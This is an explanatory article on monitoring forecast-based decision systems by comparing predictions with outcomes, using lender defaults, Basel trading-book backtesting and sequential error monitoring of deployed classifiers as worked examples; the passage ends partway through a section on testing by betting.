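# Monitoring decision systems by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and making their rules more cautious when the assumptions fail

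## Forecasts, decisions and the assumptions that connect them

Banks, hospitals, online platforms and robot makers run systems that turn forecasts into actions. A bank uses a model's estimate of the chance that an applicant will default to decide whether to lend. A clinician uses a model's estimate of the chance that a patient will return to the hospital within a month to decide whether to book a follow-up visit. The decision rule, which some fields call a policy, maps each forecast to an action. Monitoring such a system means waiting for the outcomes, comparing them with the forecasts and judging whether the difference, called the discrepancy, is too large to be luck. If it is, the people in charge can make the rule more cautious while they look for the fault.

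This kind of monitoring is decades old. Factories use a control chart from the 1950s that adds up deviations from a target and signals when the running total crosses a limit. Banks routinely compare forecasts with outcomes. European supervisors call this backtesting, and US regulators call it outcomes analysis in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Acting on a forecast requires an accurate model and two further assumptions. The first is that the world resembles the data the model learned from. Statisticians call a difference between the two distribution shift. The second is that actions will have the effects their planners expect. This is a causal assumption, which is a claim about how an action affects an outcome or why people took certain actions in the past. Such claims cannot be verified from the model's training data alone.

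### A lender with a 5% rule

Suppose a lender approves a loan whenever its model estimates the applicant's risk of default within a year at below 5%. The model uses one applicant's income, job and repayment history to estimate a risk of 3.1%, so the lender makes the loan. A year later, the borrower either has defaulted or has not. That one outcome is almost no evidence of whether the model is accurate, because about three in a hundred such borrowers should default even if its estimates are correct. Comparing forecasts with outcomes becomes informative only over many loans.

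Suppose the lender has 2,000 approved loans with a mean forecast of 4%. It expects 80 defaults and gets 140, a rate of 7%. Could that be bad luck? If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard error of the default rate is

$$\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96 / 2000} \approx 0.0044,$$

or 0.44 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is almost seven standard errors, far beyond anything that luck would plausibly produce.

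That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that defaults are independent, but borrowers go through the same recessions, which can make their defaults correlated. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the variance of the default rate becomes $p(1-p)[1/n + (1-1/n)\rho]$, and the second term does not shrink as the lender makes more loans. With $\rho = 0.001$, the standard error is 0.76 points and the gap is still about four standard errors. With $\rho = 0.01$, which is also a small correlation, the standard error is 2 points and the gap is only 1.5 standard errors.

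Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, compared forecast and realised default rates at EU banks with data from 2017 to 2024. For loans to small and medium-sized companies, the standard test, which assumes that defaults are independent, flagged 16.7% of exposures as having forecasts that were too low. When they allowed for correlation between borrowers and from year to year, the share fell to about 3%, so roughly four-fifths of the flagged exposure had been flagged because of the independence assumption. They add that banks' reported forecasts are meant as long-run averages, so a single bad year is weak evidence against them.

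So chance is an unlikely explanation in the lender's case, unless its borrowers shared a large common shock. We assume from here on that they did not.

### Shifts in the borrowers and in the records

A covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes unchanged. Such a shift explains the lender's gap only if the new applicants belong to a group that the model had always misjudged. Riskier applicants alone would not produce the gap, because a sound model gives them higher forecasts, and the mean forecast of 4% already reflects whoever the lender approved. Suppose the model forecasts 4% for self-employed borrowers whose true default rate is 12%, and is right about everybody else. While they make up 2% of borrowers, the overall default rate is 4.16% and nobody notices the error. After an advertising campaign raises their share to 37.5%, the overall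 rate is 7%.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, rents go up, and people with the same income, job and repayment history as last year's borrowers now default more often. The applications look the same as before, so a lender that monitored only its inputs would miss the change. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a comparison across many real datasets in which concept shift contributed most to lost performance. Some taxonomies, including the one that *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) adopts, add prior-probability shift, a change in the overall share of defaulters. In general, this changes both the mix of applicants and the risk of default for a given application.

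The split between covariate and concept shift can be exact. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write $Z_0(x)$ for the model's average loss on people with inputs $x$ in the old data and $Z_1(x)$ for the same quantity in the new data. With $E_0$ and $E_1$ as averages over the old and the new population, the total change in loss is

$$\big(E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]\big) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0].$$

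The bracketed part replaces the old applicants with the new ones while keeping the old relation between inputs and outcomes. The remainder then changes that relation for the new applicants. The bracketed part accounts for all of the change in the case of the self-employed borrowers and none of it in the case of the rents.

The right repair depends on why a model's accuracy fell. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts employment from census data. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the kinds of people the model got wrong in West Virginia, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If people with the same demographics are employed at different rates in the two states, somebody has to collect Maryland data or find better inputs.

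The default rate can also change when nothing has happened to the borrowers. If the collections department starts to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90, the rate jumps immediately. Faults in the input data cause similar problems. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a failed job that leaves old values in a table and a parsing error that makes customers look less active than they are.

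### What will happen, and what an action will cause

The lender's rule also gave every approved applicant a credit limit above the lender's standard one, but the forecasts were for borrowers at the standard limit.

Each borrower has two potential outcomes: what would happen at the standard limit and what would happen at the higher one. The effect of the higher limit is the difference between them. Nobody ever observes both for the same person, which is why causal claims need assumptions that forecasts can do without. Suppose the true rates are these, with half of the approved borrowers in each income band:

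| Income band | Default rate at standard limit | Default rate at higher limit | Share of past borrowers with the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3.2% | 4% | 95% |
| Lower | 4.8% | 10% | 5% |

The model's forecasts average 4% and are exactly right for the standard limit, but the actual average at the higher limit is 7%. This difference reproduces the whole discrepancy without any distribution shift or any error in the model's forecasts for borrowers at the standard limit.

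Higher limits raise defaults in both bands, but the lender's records led it to think they were harmless. With equal numbers of past borrowers in the two bands, 4.3% of those with the higher limit had defaulted, compared with 4.7% of those with the standard limit. Borrowers with higher limits had slightly fewer defaults because loan officers had mostly given those limits to people with higher incomes, who default less anyway. This is confounding, in which a common cause of the action and the outcome makes their association differ from the action's effect. *The Causal Learning of Retail Delinquency* (Huang, Leung and colleagues, 2020), which uses the records of an e-commerce lender, gives income as its example of a confounder for the same reason.

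Their broader point is that an accurate estimate of who will default is not an accurate estimate of how borrowers respond to a credit decision. "Will this applicant default?" is a question about what happens under the lender's usual practice. "Would a higher limit make this applicant default?" is a question about an action, and a model can do very well on one and badly on the other. (When a forecast alters its own outcome through the action it prompts, the literature speaks of performativity.)

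*Multi-Treatment-DML* (2025) uses personal-loan data to estimate the effect of higher limits on default risk. The estimated risk rises roughly linearly with the size of the increase, and more steeply for borrowers of medium creditworthiness than for the most creditworthy. The paper takes this linearity as a sign that its method removed the selection bias, but a biased estimate can also be linear, so the slopes may still be biased.

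The lender's comparison would have been fair under exchangeability, which means that borrowers with and without the higher limit had the same potential outcomes on average. Assigning limits by lottery makes the groups exchangeable in expectation. Without a lottery, analysts usually assume conditional exchangeability, which means that the groups are comparable among people with the same recorded inputs. In the table, comparing borrowers within each band gives the right effects, 0.8 points and 5.2 points.

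*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) pairs this assumption with positivity, the requirement that every kind of person had some chance of getting either action. They note that the data cannot verify the assumptions. If the loan officers also raised limits for applicants who sounded reliable on the phone, and nobody wrote that down, the comparison within bands would be biased too, and the recorded data would not show by how much.

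### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

The lender also learns about defaults only among the people it approved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can distort the evidence. It uses an unusual dataset of 1,967 loans that the lender Monedo had approved at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted normally.

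In one simulation, the bad rate among the applicants that a scorecard ranked safest was about 1.4% when measured on accepted loans alone, but 21% on a representative sample. This error is harder to correct when staff overrule the score for reasons outside the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant, because accepted and rejected applicants then differ in ways the model has no input for. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recomputed applicants' risk while allowing for such hidden differences. Applicants in the same tenth of an ordinary score, built only on funded loans, had noticeably different levels of recomputed risk.

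Monitoring can show the lender that it was too lenient, but hardly that it was too strict, because the people it wrongly turned away never get the chance to repay. Greater caution makes this worse. If the lender cuts its threshold from 5% to 3%, it stops collecting evidence on everyone between those values, including any evidence that the cut was a mistake. Approving a small random share of applicants would continue to provide this evidence, but would also lead to more defaults.

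The forecast of 4% depended on several assumptions: defaults are nearly independent, there is no influx of borrowers whom the model misjudges, the relation between inputs and default is stable, the definition of default is unchanged, and the credit limits do not increase defaults. A rate of 7% is strong evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it does not show which. Leest and colleagues make the same point about shift alarms in general, which indicate that something changed but not why. A small discrepancy does not prove that the assumptions hold, either. A booming economy can lower defaults by as much as the higher limits raise them, in which case the forecast matches the outcome even though two assumptions are false.

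### False alarms and late alarms

A monitor raises an alarm when a discrepancy exceeds a chosen cut-off. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm although the assumption it tests still holds. Its detection delay is the time, or the number of observed outcomes, between a shift and the alarm. For a given test and stream of outcomes, lowering one raises the other, because ruling out chance as the cause of a discrepancy requires waiting for more evidence.

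If the true default rate rises from 4% to 5%, defaults are independent, and the lender runs a single test with a false alarm rate of 5%, it needs about 1,040 completed loans for an even chance of an alarm. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it needs about 3,670. A rise to 7% requires only about a ninth as many loans in each case. The lender must also wait a year to learn each loan's outcome, and it keeps approving loans under the faulty rule in the meantime.

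Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A lender that tests a new batch of loans every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing is wrong. Sequential monitors therefore set their limits to control the chance of a false alarm over a whole period. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues held the false alarm rate to 10% over 4,000 time points.

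The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) give a halted production line and denied loans as examples. Singh and colleagues worry about alarm fatigue, in which staff stop reacting after too many trivial alerts. They ask experts to set in advance the smallest loss of performance and the smallest subgroup that warrant an alert.

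### Making the rule more cautious

The simplest way to tighten the lender's rule is to lower the threshold, say from 5% to 4%. The lender then loses the business of applicants who fall between the two thresholds, most of whom would have repaid. Timans and colleagues automate a version of this by testing many candidate thresholds side by side and rejecting each one whose losses have grown too large to be due to chance. If none survives, the model itself needs replacing. Their false alarm guarantee covers each threshold over time, but not switching to whichever surviving threshold looks best.

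A safety margin raises the forecast instead. For a yes-or-no decision, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold, but forecasts also feed into loan prices, reserves and the capital that regulators require. Casellina and colleagues estimate that prudent recalibration of the forecasts that failed their tests would lower core capital ratios across the banks by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points, with the upper figure coming from the test that assumes independence. However, the average forecast in their data was already about 1.5 times the realised default rate, and they warn that undue conservatism can hurt a bank's profits and its ability to fund the economy.

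If one part of the system is suspect, a fallback rule that does not rely on it may be better. The lender could give everyone the standard limit, or return to an older, cruder scorecard, and accept some lost revenue or accuracy. It could also abstain by passing doubtful applications to a human underwriter. That takes staff time and delays applicants. It also makes exchangeability harder to defend in later analyses of the data, because underwriters decide partly on things that nobody records. Stopping new lending prevents further bad loans, but it ends the income from new loans and eventually the supply of outcomes that could show when it is safe to resume.

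The Federal Reserve guidance lists milder responses to a deteriorating model: recalibration, redevelopment and "overlays", which are adjustments to the model's output. It also suggests limiting a model's use when a bank has to rely on it before validating it. The guidance is advisory and states that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism.

Because the discrepancy doesn't identify its cause, tightening the rule can reduce defaults without fixing what caused them. In the table, the higher limits caused all the excess defaults. If the lender cuts its threshold to 4%, it drops the entire lower income band, and 4% of its remaining borrowers default. If it instead gives everyone the standard limit, the default rate is also 4%, but it makes twice as many loans. Multiplying every forecast by a margin of 1.75, the ratio of 7 to 4, would raise the 3.2% forecasts to 5.6%, and the lender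 would reject everyone.

The lower threshold also hides the fault. It leaves 1,000 loans with a forecast default rate of 3.2% and an actual rate of 4%, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would not raise an alarm for a gap that small, so the credit limits would not change.

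## Bank trading losses and the capital multiplier

In the lender's case, somebody had to notice the excess defaults and decide how far to tighten the rule. For banks' trading portfolios, supervisors set most of this procedure in advance. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of supervisors and central banks whose standards member countries turn into law. Since 1996, its rules have tied the capital a bank must hold against trading losses to how often those losses exceeded the bank's own forecasts.

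### Counting breaches

At the end of each trading day, a bank forecasts the loss that its portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. This forecast is its value at risk, or VaR. If the VaR for the next day is $10 million and the portfolio loses $12 million, the bank records a breach, which regulators call an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts its breaches over the last 250 trading days, roughly a year.

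The count sets a multiplier, $m$, on the bank's capital requirement. Capital is the funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, describe the US version. Apart from some add-ons, the requirement is

$$m \times (\text{VaR} + \text{stressed VaR}),$$

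where stressed VaR is the same kind of forecast, calibrated to an especially bad period such as 2008. The forecasts in this formula look ten days ahead. The backtest uses one-day forecasts, because a bank's positions change too much in ten days for a fair comparison.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability if the true breach rate is 1% | Probability if the true breach rate is 2% |
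|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* explains that the increases in the multiplier should roughly correct the error in the forecasts. Five breaches in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. The same calculation for ten breaches, a rate of 4%, gives a multiplier of 4.0. Extreme losses may be more common than a normal distribution implies, and the multiplier would then have to rise further.

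### Which profits and losses to compare

A bank's actual result for a day includes fees, commissions and the gains and losses on positions that its traders opened after the forecast. VaR covers none of these, because it is a forecast for the portfolio held the evening before. US banks therefore compare it with hypothetical profit and loss, which is the result they would have had if that portfolio had stayed unchanged.

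If a bank compares its VaR with actual results, steady fee income could hide losses that the model should have forecast, and losses from trading during the day could cause a breach when nothing was wrong with the model. But actual losses use up a bank's capital, and the Committee urges banks to run both comparisons. Actual results can also show that a bank's trading is more volatile than its VaR implies, even if the bank calculated the VaR correctly.

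### False alarms and missed failures

The probabilities in the table assume that breaches on different days are independent. A correct model averages 2.5 breaches a year, but under this assumption it has five or more in 10.8% of years. About one correct model in nine therefore gets a higher multiplier each year by chance. A correct model has ten or more breaches in only about one year in 4,000.

Missed failures are more common. A model with a true breach rate of 2%, twice what it should be, has five breaches a year on average. The probability that it has four or fewer is

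$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}\,0.02^{k}\,0.98^{250-k} \approx 0.439,$$

so it has a 44% chance of escaping any penalty. If daily results are normally distributed, this model's VaR is about 12% too low. A model with a breach rate of 3%, whose VaR is about 19% too low, still escapes 12.8% of the time. Starting the penalties at four breaches instead of five would catch more bad models, but would raise the false alarm rate from 10.8% to 24.2%. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, which is why the Committee chose three zones and a graduated penalty.

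Even with the penalties, a lax model slightly lowers a bank's average capital requirement. The probability-weighted average multiplier is 3.05 for the correct model and 3.32 for the model with a 2% breach rate. But the second model's VaR is 12% lower, so the bank using it holds about 4% less capital on average, if its stressed VaR is too low by the same proportion. Supervisors therefore have to deter lax models in other ways, such as questioning the bank, demanding a better model and, in the worst cases, withdrawing permission to use the model.

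The count also responds slowly to change. If a model's breach rate jumps from 1% to 4%, the average number of breaches in the 250-day window takes about 83 trading days, or four months, to reach five. Each breach stays in the window for a year, even if the bank has fixed the fault. Checking the count every quarter also raises the chance of a false alarm over the year, as the lender's monthly tests did.

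Counting breaches misses some errors. A loss of $11 million and a loss of $100 million each count as one breach of a $10 million VaR, although the Committee asks supervisors to consider the size of a breach. A VaR that is much too high leads to few breaches and leaves the multiplier at 3.00.

### Breaches that come in clusters

Breaches in a market crisis, like defaults in a recession, are not independent. Turmoil lasts for weeks, and a model fitted to data from a calm year can be wrong day after day.

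In an extreme case of clustering, each of the year's 50 trading weeks has a 1% chance of a breach on all five days and otherwise has none. The long-run breach rate is still exactly 1%, but the chance of five or more breaches in a year rises from 10.8% to 39.5%, and the chance of ten or more rises from 0.025% to 8.9%. If breaches come in pairs, the effect is smaller, and the two chances are 13.1% and 0.9%.

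A high count is then much weaker evidence against the model. Five or more breaches are 5.2 times as likely at a breach rate of 2% as at 1% when days are independent, but only 1.6 times as likely with weekly clusters.

### March 2020

Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that the nine systemically important US banks in their data had 57 breaches in the first quarter of 2020, when markets crashed at the start of the pandemic. That is an average of 6.3 per bank, whereas a correct model would be expected to produce 0.6 per bank in a quarter of about 62 trading days. Credit trading contributed to 50 of the 57 breaches and interest-rate trading to 32.

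Were the banks' models bad, or would any model have failed? The researchers tested six benchmark models over the same quarter on a simple portfolio of US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds in equal parts. The best were GARCH models, which forecast tomorrow's variance from today's variance and the size of today's surprise:

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t^2 + \beta\,\sigma_t^2.$$

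A GARCH model reacts to turmoil faster than one that gives equal weight to every day of the past year. It still had six breaches with fresh data and regularly updated parameters, nine with parameters frozen in 2019, and 11 when the data also arrived a week late. The two models based directly on past returns had nine each. The banks averaged 6.3 breaches, close to the best of these results, so the researchers concluded that market conditions were the main cause.

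This comparison probably makes the banks' forecasts look better than they were. Earlier research cited in the note found that banks' VaR forecasts tended to be too high, which the researchers acknowledge may have reduced the number of breaches. A bank with a generous safety margin may have forecast volatility worse than a benchmark with no margin, even if both had six breaches. The researchers also cite evidence that the models of individual trading desks were slow to take in new information during the crash. The note presents a rise in $\alpha$ from 0.29 to 0.39 as a sign that markets themselves had changed, but the standard errors of 0.07 and 0.11 are large enough that the rise could be due to chance.

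US regulators acted before they had this analysis. They first let banks cap their multipliers at the end-2019 level until 30 September 2020. This kept required capital about $3.3 billion, or 9%, lower than it would have been without the cap. After collecting data from the banks, they left all breaches dated 6 to 27 March out of the counts. Breaches outside those dates still counted, because regulators traced most of them to month-end valuation adjustments or to risks specific to one bank.

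Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, used an offset instead. The PRA's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks cancel the extra capital from new breaches by reducing their requirement for "risks not in VaR" (risks that the VaR model leaves out) by the same amount. This was an odd choice, since a run of breaches is no reason to think that those risks had become smaller.

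### Tightening that worsens a crisis

Regulators also worried about procyclicality, the tendency of capital requirements to rise when banks can least afford to meet them. For example, a bank with a VaR of $40 million, a stressed VaR of $100 million and a multiplier of 3.00 needs $420 million of capital. If its VaR doubles to $80 million in a crisis and six breaches raise its multiplier to 3.50, it needs $630 million. The higher VaR accounts for $120 million of the increase and the higher multiplier for the other $90 million.

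The bank has probably just lost money as well. It can meet the new requirement by selling assets or lending less, but if many banks do this at once, prices fall further and cause more breaches. Tightening the requirement can therefore make the whole system less safe, even if it would make a single bank safer.

The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) adds that some banks changed the stress period used to calculate their stressed VaR to the most recent year. The same turmoil then raised VaR, stressed VaR and the multiplier in the capital formula. Some supervisors let banks ignore the latest year when choosing the stress period.

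The $3.3 billion in extra capital required by a higher multiplier could have reduced lending or trading in 2020, but Abboud and colleagues do not estimate by how much. For most banks, market risk accounts for much less of the capital requirement than credit risk. The largest banks' actual trading results in March 2020 were positive, because gains on new positions outweighed the losses on old ones. This suggests that the breaches had not put the banks in danger, but also that the banks could have afforded some extra capital.

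A stronger argument against the exemption is that the multiplier exists partly to cover changes in the distribution of market returns, and such a change happened in March 2020. On this view, the bank needed more capital for each dollar of VaR because its forecasts were too low, whether or not a better model was available. The counterargument is that VaR rises anyway as the turbulent days enter the model's data, so a higher multiplier raises the bank's capital requirement twice for the same shock. This counterargument is good for a model that updates quickly, but much weaker for one that runs on old data.

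The date window excluded every breach in those three weeks, so a bank whose model ran on stale data received the same relief as one with the best model available.

The Committee's older guidance is more selective. Banks should explain each breach, and the guidance divides the causes into faulty systems or calculations, imprecise models, bad luck or unexpected market moves, and trading during the day. Supervisors should raise the multiplier for a faulty system or a model that is less precise than other banks' models. They can be lenient when the breaches come from a burst of volatility that nearly all models would have missed. A bank with five to nine breaches has to show that its model is sound. At ten or more, supervisors should raise the multiplier automatically except in "the most extraordinary circumstances", such as a sudden market change that causes all the breaches at once.

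It makes sense for the bank to bear the burden of proof, because it knows its model better than the supervisor does and can usually find something unusual about the market on a bad day. But in a crisis, every bank blames unusual markets at the same time, and checking their claims takes months. A temporary cap gave US regulators time to investigate. After collecting the data, they could have judged the breaches bank by bank instead of by the date they occurred.

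### Expected shortfall and tests for each desk

In January 2019, the Committee agreed to replace these rules with the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). For banks that use their own models, the FRTB replaces VaR in the capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed a chosen cut-off. Suppose two portfolios each lose more than $10 million on 1% of days. On those days, one loses $11 million on average and the other $100 million. They have the same VaR, but the second has a far larger expected shortfall.

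Banks calibrate expected shortfall only to a period of stress, so the requirement should rise less when markets become turbulent. In outline, it is the larger of

$$\text{ES} + \text{SES} \quad \text{and} \quad m \times \text{ES}_{\text{avg}} + \text{SES}_{\text{avg}}.$$

ES is the expected shortfall of the risks a bank can model, and the averages cover the last 60 days. SES is a separate charge for risks with too few real market prices to model reliably. The multiplier starts at 1.5 and rises to 2 as breaches accumulate across the bank. The maximum increase is one third, the same as in the earlier range of 3 to 4, but the multiplier no longer applies to the whole formula.

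Breaches are still counted against VaR because a bank can check every day whether a loss exceeded it, whereas a single day's loss cannot confirm or refute a forecast of the average loss over rare days. The backtest therefore still measures only how often extreme losses occur, although capital now depends on how large they are.

The FRTB also tests each trading desk separately, because one desk's gains can hide another's losses in a bank-wide test. A desk with too many breaches can lose approval for its model and have to fall back on the standardised approach, in which regulators' formulas set the capital requirement, usually at a higher level.

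Each desk must also pass a profit-and-loss attribution test. The bank calculates the desk's daily profit or loss twice from the same market moves, once with the pricing systems behind its accounts and once with the simpler pricing in its risk model. The two series should move together and have similar distributions. If a desk holds one airline's bonds but its risk model represents them with an index of all airline bonds, bad news about that airline will produce a large loss in the accounts and almost none in the risk model.

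Both calculations use market moves that have already happened, so the test does not depend on whether the bank forecast them. A mismatch therefore suggests that the risk model omits or misprices something. The test also uses data from every trading day, whereas a backtest depends on a few extreme ones. But a model can price every position correctly and still underestimate how far markets will move, so desks need both tests.

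Two documents from July 2021 disagree about what relief supervisors could give banks in a future crisis. According to Abboud and colleagues, the FRTB gives supervisors flexibility over both desk approvals and the bank-wide multiplier. According to the *Early lessons* report, in extraordinary circumstances supervisors may excuse desks that fail either test, but this discretion does not cover the bank-wide count of breaches. They can discard a bank-wide breach if it comes from a risk that is too hard to model and the separate charge for that risk exceeds the day's loss. The Basel Committee wrote both the standard and the *Early lessons* report, so the report is probably right. If so, the new standard would not allow a blanket exclusion like that of March 2020.

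### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In early December 2026, banks in the US, the EU and the UK are still waiting for the new internal-model rules to take effect.

US regulators issued a new proposal in March 2026. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes it as a move towards more standardised rules, which would use the trading desk as the basic unit for measuring market risk and explicitly aim to make capital less procyclical. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The proposal set no implementation date (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Until a new rule takes effect, the 1996 multiplier table still applies.

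The European Commission plans to apply the FRTB from 1 January 2027, with three years of relief for banks whose capital requirements would otherwise rise. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* calls the main instrument a "multiplier", but it offsets those increases and does not depend on breaches. The European Parliament and the Council were still reviewing the measure in August, according to Mondaq's *Daily FSR Update* (2026). The Commission is also preparing permanent changes, which were still unsettled in December, according to Wilkes (2026), *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

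In the UK, the internal-model rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the package. The PRA has proposed monitoring the results of the profit-and-loss attribution test for three years, instead of one, before they could affect capital requirements. It wants more data to check that the pass marks are set at the right level.

Many banks may never use the new tests. Bank of Montreal and UBS, already subject to the FRTB, chose the standardised approach (Wood 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The EU's temporary relief has done little to encourage banks to use their own models (Bautzer 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). Even with further reforms, risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of these models, on a limited number of desks (Wilkes 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory,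 risk managers say*).

A bank that uses only the standardised approach has no backtesting multiplier, so a run of breaches in a crisis cannot raise its capital requirement. But that requirement depends on regulators' formulas, and this backtest does not correct it when the formulas underestimate the bank's losses.

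## Rising error in a deployed classifier

Bank supervisors count breaches once a quarter and look up the result in a fixed table. The operator of a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, may see new outcomes every day and want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The operator also has to decide which changes should trigger an alarm, because the inputs to a deployed model change constantly and many of the changes are harmless.

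Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a monitor for this situation. It compares the model's average loss in use, $R_T$, with its average loss on data like those it was built on, $R_S$. The operator chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the monitor should raise an alarm only if

$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon.$$

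A shift that raises the loss by more than the tolerance is harmful. The monitor ignores all other shifts, however large.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

In one simulation, a classifier separates two overlapping groups of cases, and a quarter of the original cases belong to the second group. The best possible classifier for this mix is wrong about 12.7% of the time. Its error rate depends on the mix because it misclassifies 33% of the second group but only 6% of the first. The error rate drops to 8.7% if the second group's share falls to 10%, and reaches 30% if the share rises to 90%. A test for any change in the mix would flag both shifts, but if an increase in the error rate of up to 5 percentage points is tolerable, only a share above about 44% is harmful.

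A covariate shift can raise the error just as much, even though the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Another of their simulations places points either near the centre of a circle or near its edge. The original data cover only a third of the edge, so a straight line separates the two groups well. After deployment, points appear all the way round the edge, and the line misclassifies roughly a third of them. An operator therefore can't decide whether to act just from knowing that a shift is a covariate shift.

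### Why daily testing inflates false alarms

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, as with the lender's monthly tests. Each of those tests used a new batch of loans. If a classifier's operator runs an ordinary test every day on all the outcomes so far, the tests share most of their data. The daily chances of a false alarm then don't simply add up, but the chance of having had at least one keeps rising, and an operator who keeps testing for long enough is certain to get one.

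Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose true rate was 60%. They computed a standard lower confidence bound at 100 points between the 20th and the 1,000th outcome, and repeated this 1,000 times. The bound should have exceeded the true rate in at most 10% of runs. It stayed within that limit at each point taken alone, but the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true rate at least once soon passed 10%.

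One remedy is to divide a total false alarm rate of 5% among the tests. If the $i$-th test gets a share proportional to $1/i^2$, the shares add up to 5% even over infinitely many tests, but the tenth test has a false alarm rate of only 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. Such strict tests are slow to detect a real shift, and they are stricter than necessary because the division ignores the overlap between one day's data and the next.

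A confidence sequence avoids the division. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen sample size. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the operator can check it after every outcome and stop at any time. Its intervals are wider than ordinary ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) uses a confidence sequence for normally distributed data whose interval after 1,000 observations is about 2.1 times as wide as the ordinary one.

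The monitor needs two of these bounds. It computes an upper bound on the original error rate once, from a held-out sample, and updates a lower bound on the current error rate as outcomes arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of any false alarm over the classifier's lifetime is at most 5%.

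Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on images by training a small neural network on clean pictures of handwritten digits. They then gave it either clean or distorted pictures in batches of 50 and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points, with 50 runs for each kind of picture. Clean pictures did not harm performance. The distortions included blur, a zigzag line drawn over the digit, and translation, which moves the digit within the frame. Only translation consistently harmed performance, and the result held when they retrained the network five times. Translation would hardly trouble a person, so an operator who judged the distortions by eye would probably have worried about the wrong ones.

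A second experiment tested a more cautious rule on a classifier that gave a set of possible labels for each photograph. The sets were meant to miss the true label at most 10% of the time. Adding fog to the photographs raised the miss rate, but only the heaviest of three levels consistently raised it by more than the tolerance of 5 points. When the researchers tightened the target to 5%, fog did less harm, but the heaviest fog still triggered the alarm. The stricter target also made the sets larger, and larger sets are less useful to people who have to act on them.

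### Testing by betting

The tightest bounds in several of these simulations came from a technique called testing by betting. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the classifier's error rate is above a tolerated rate $m$. Let $z_i$ be the loss on case $i$, which is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. After $t$ outcomes, the bettor's wealth is

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - m)\big).$$

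The bettor chooses the size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, before seeing the outcome, and keeps it between 0 and $1/m$ so that the wealth never becomes negative. Each factor averages 1 if the true error rate is $m$, and at most 1 if it is lower. In either case, no strategy can make the wealth grow on average, which makes it a test martingale.

Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms. If the error rate is within the tolerance,

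$$P\big(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

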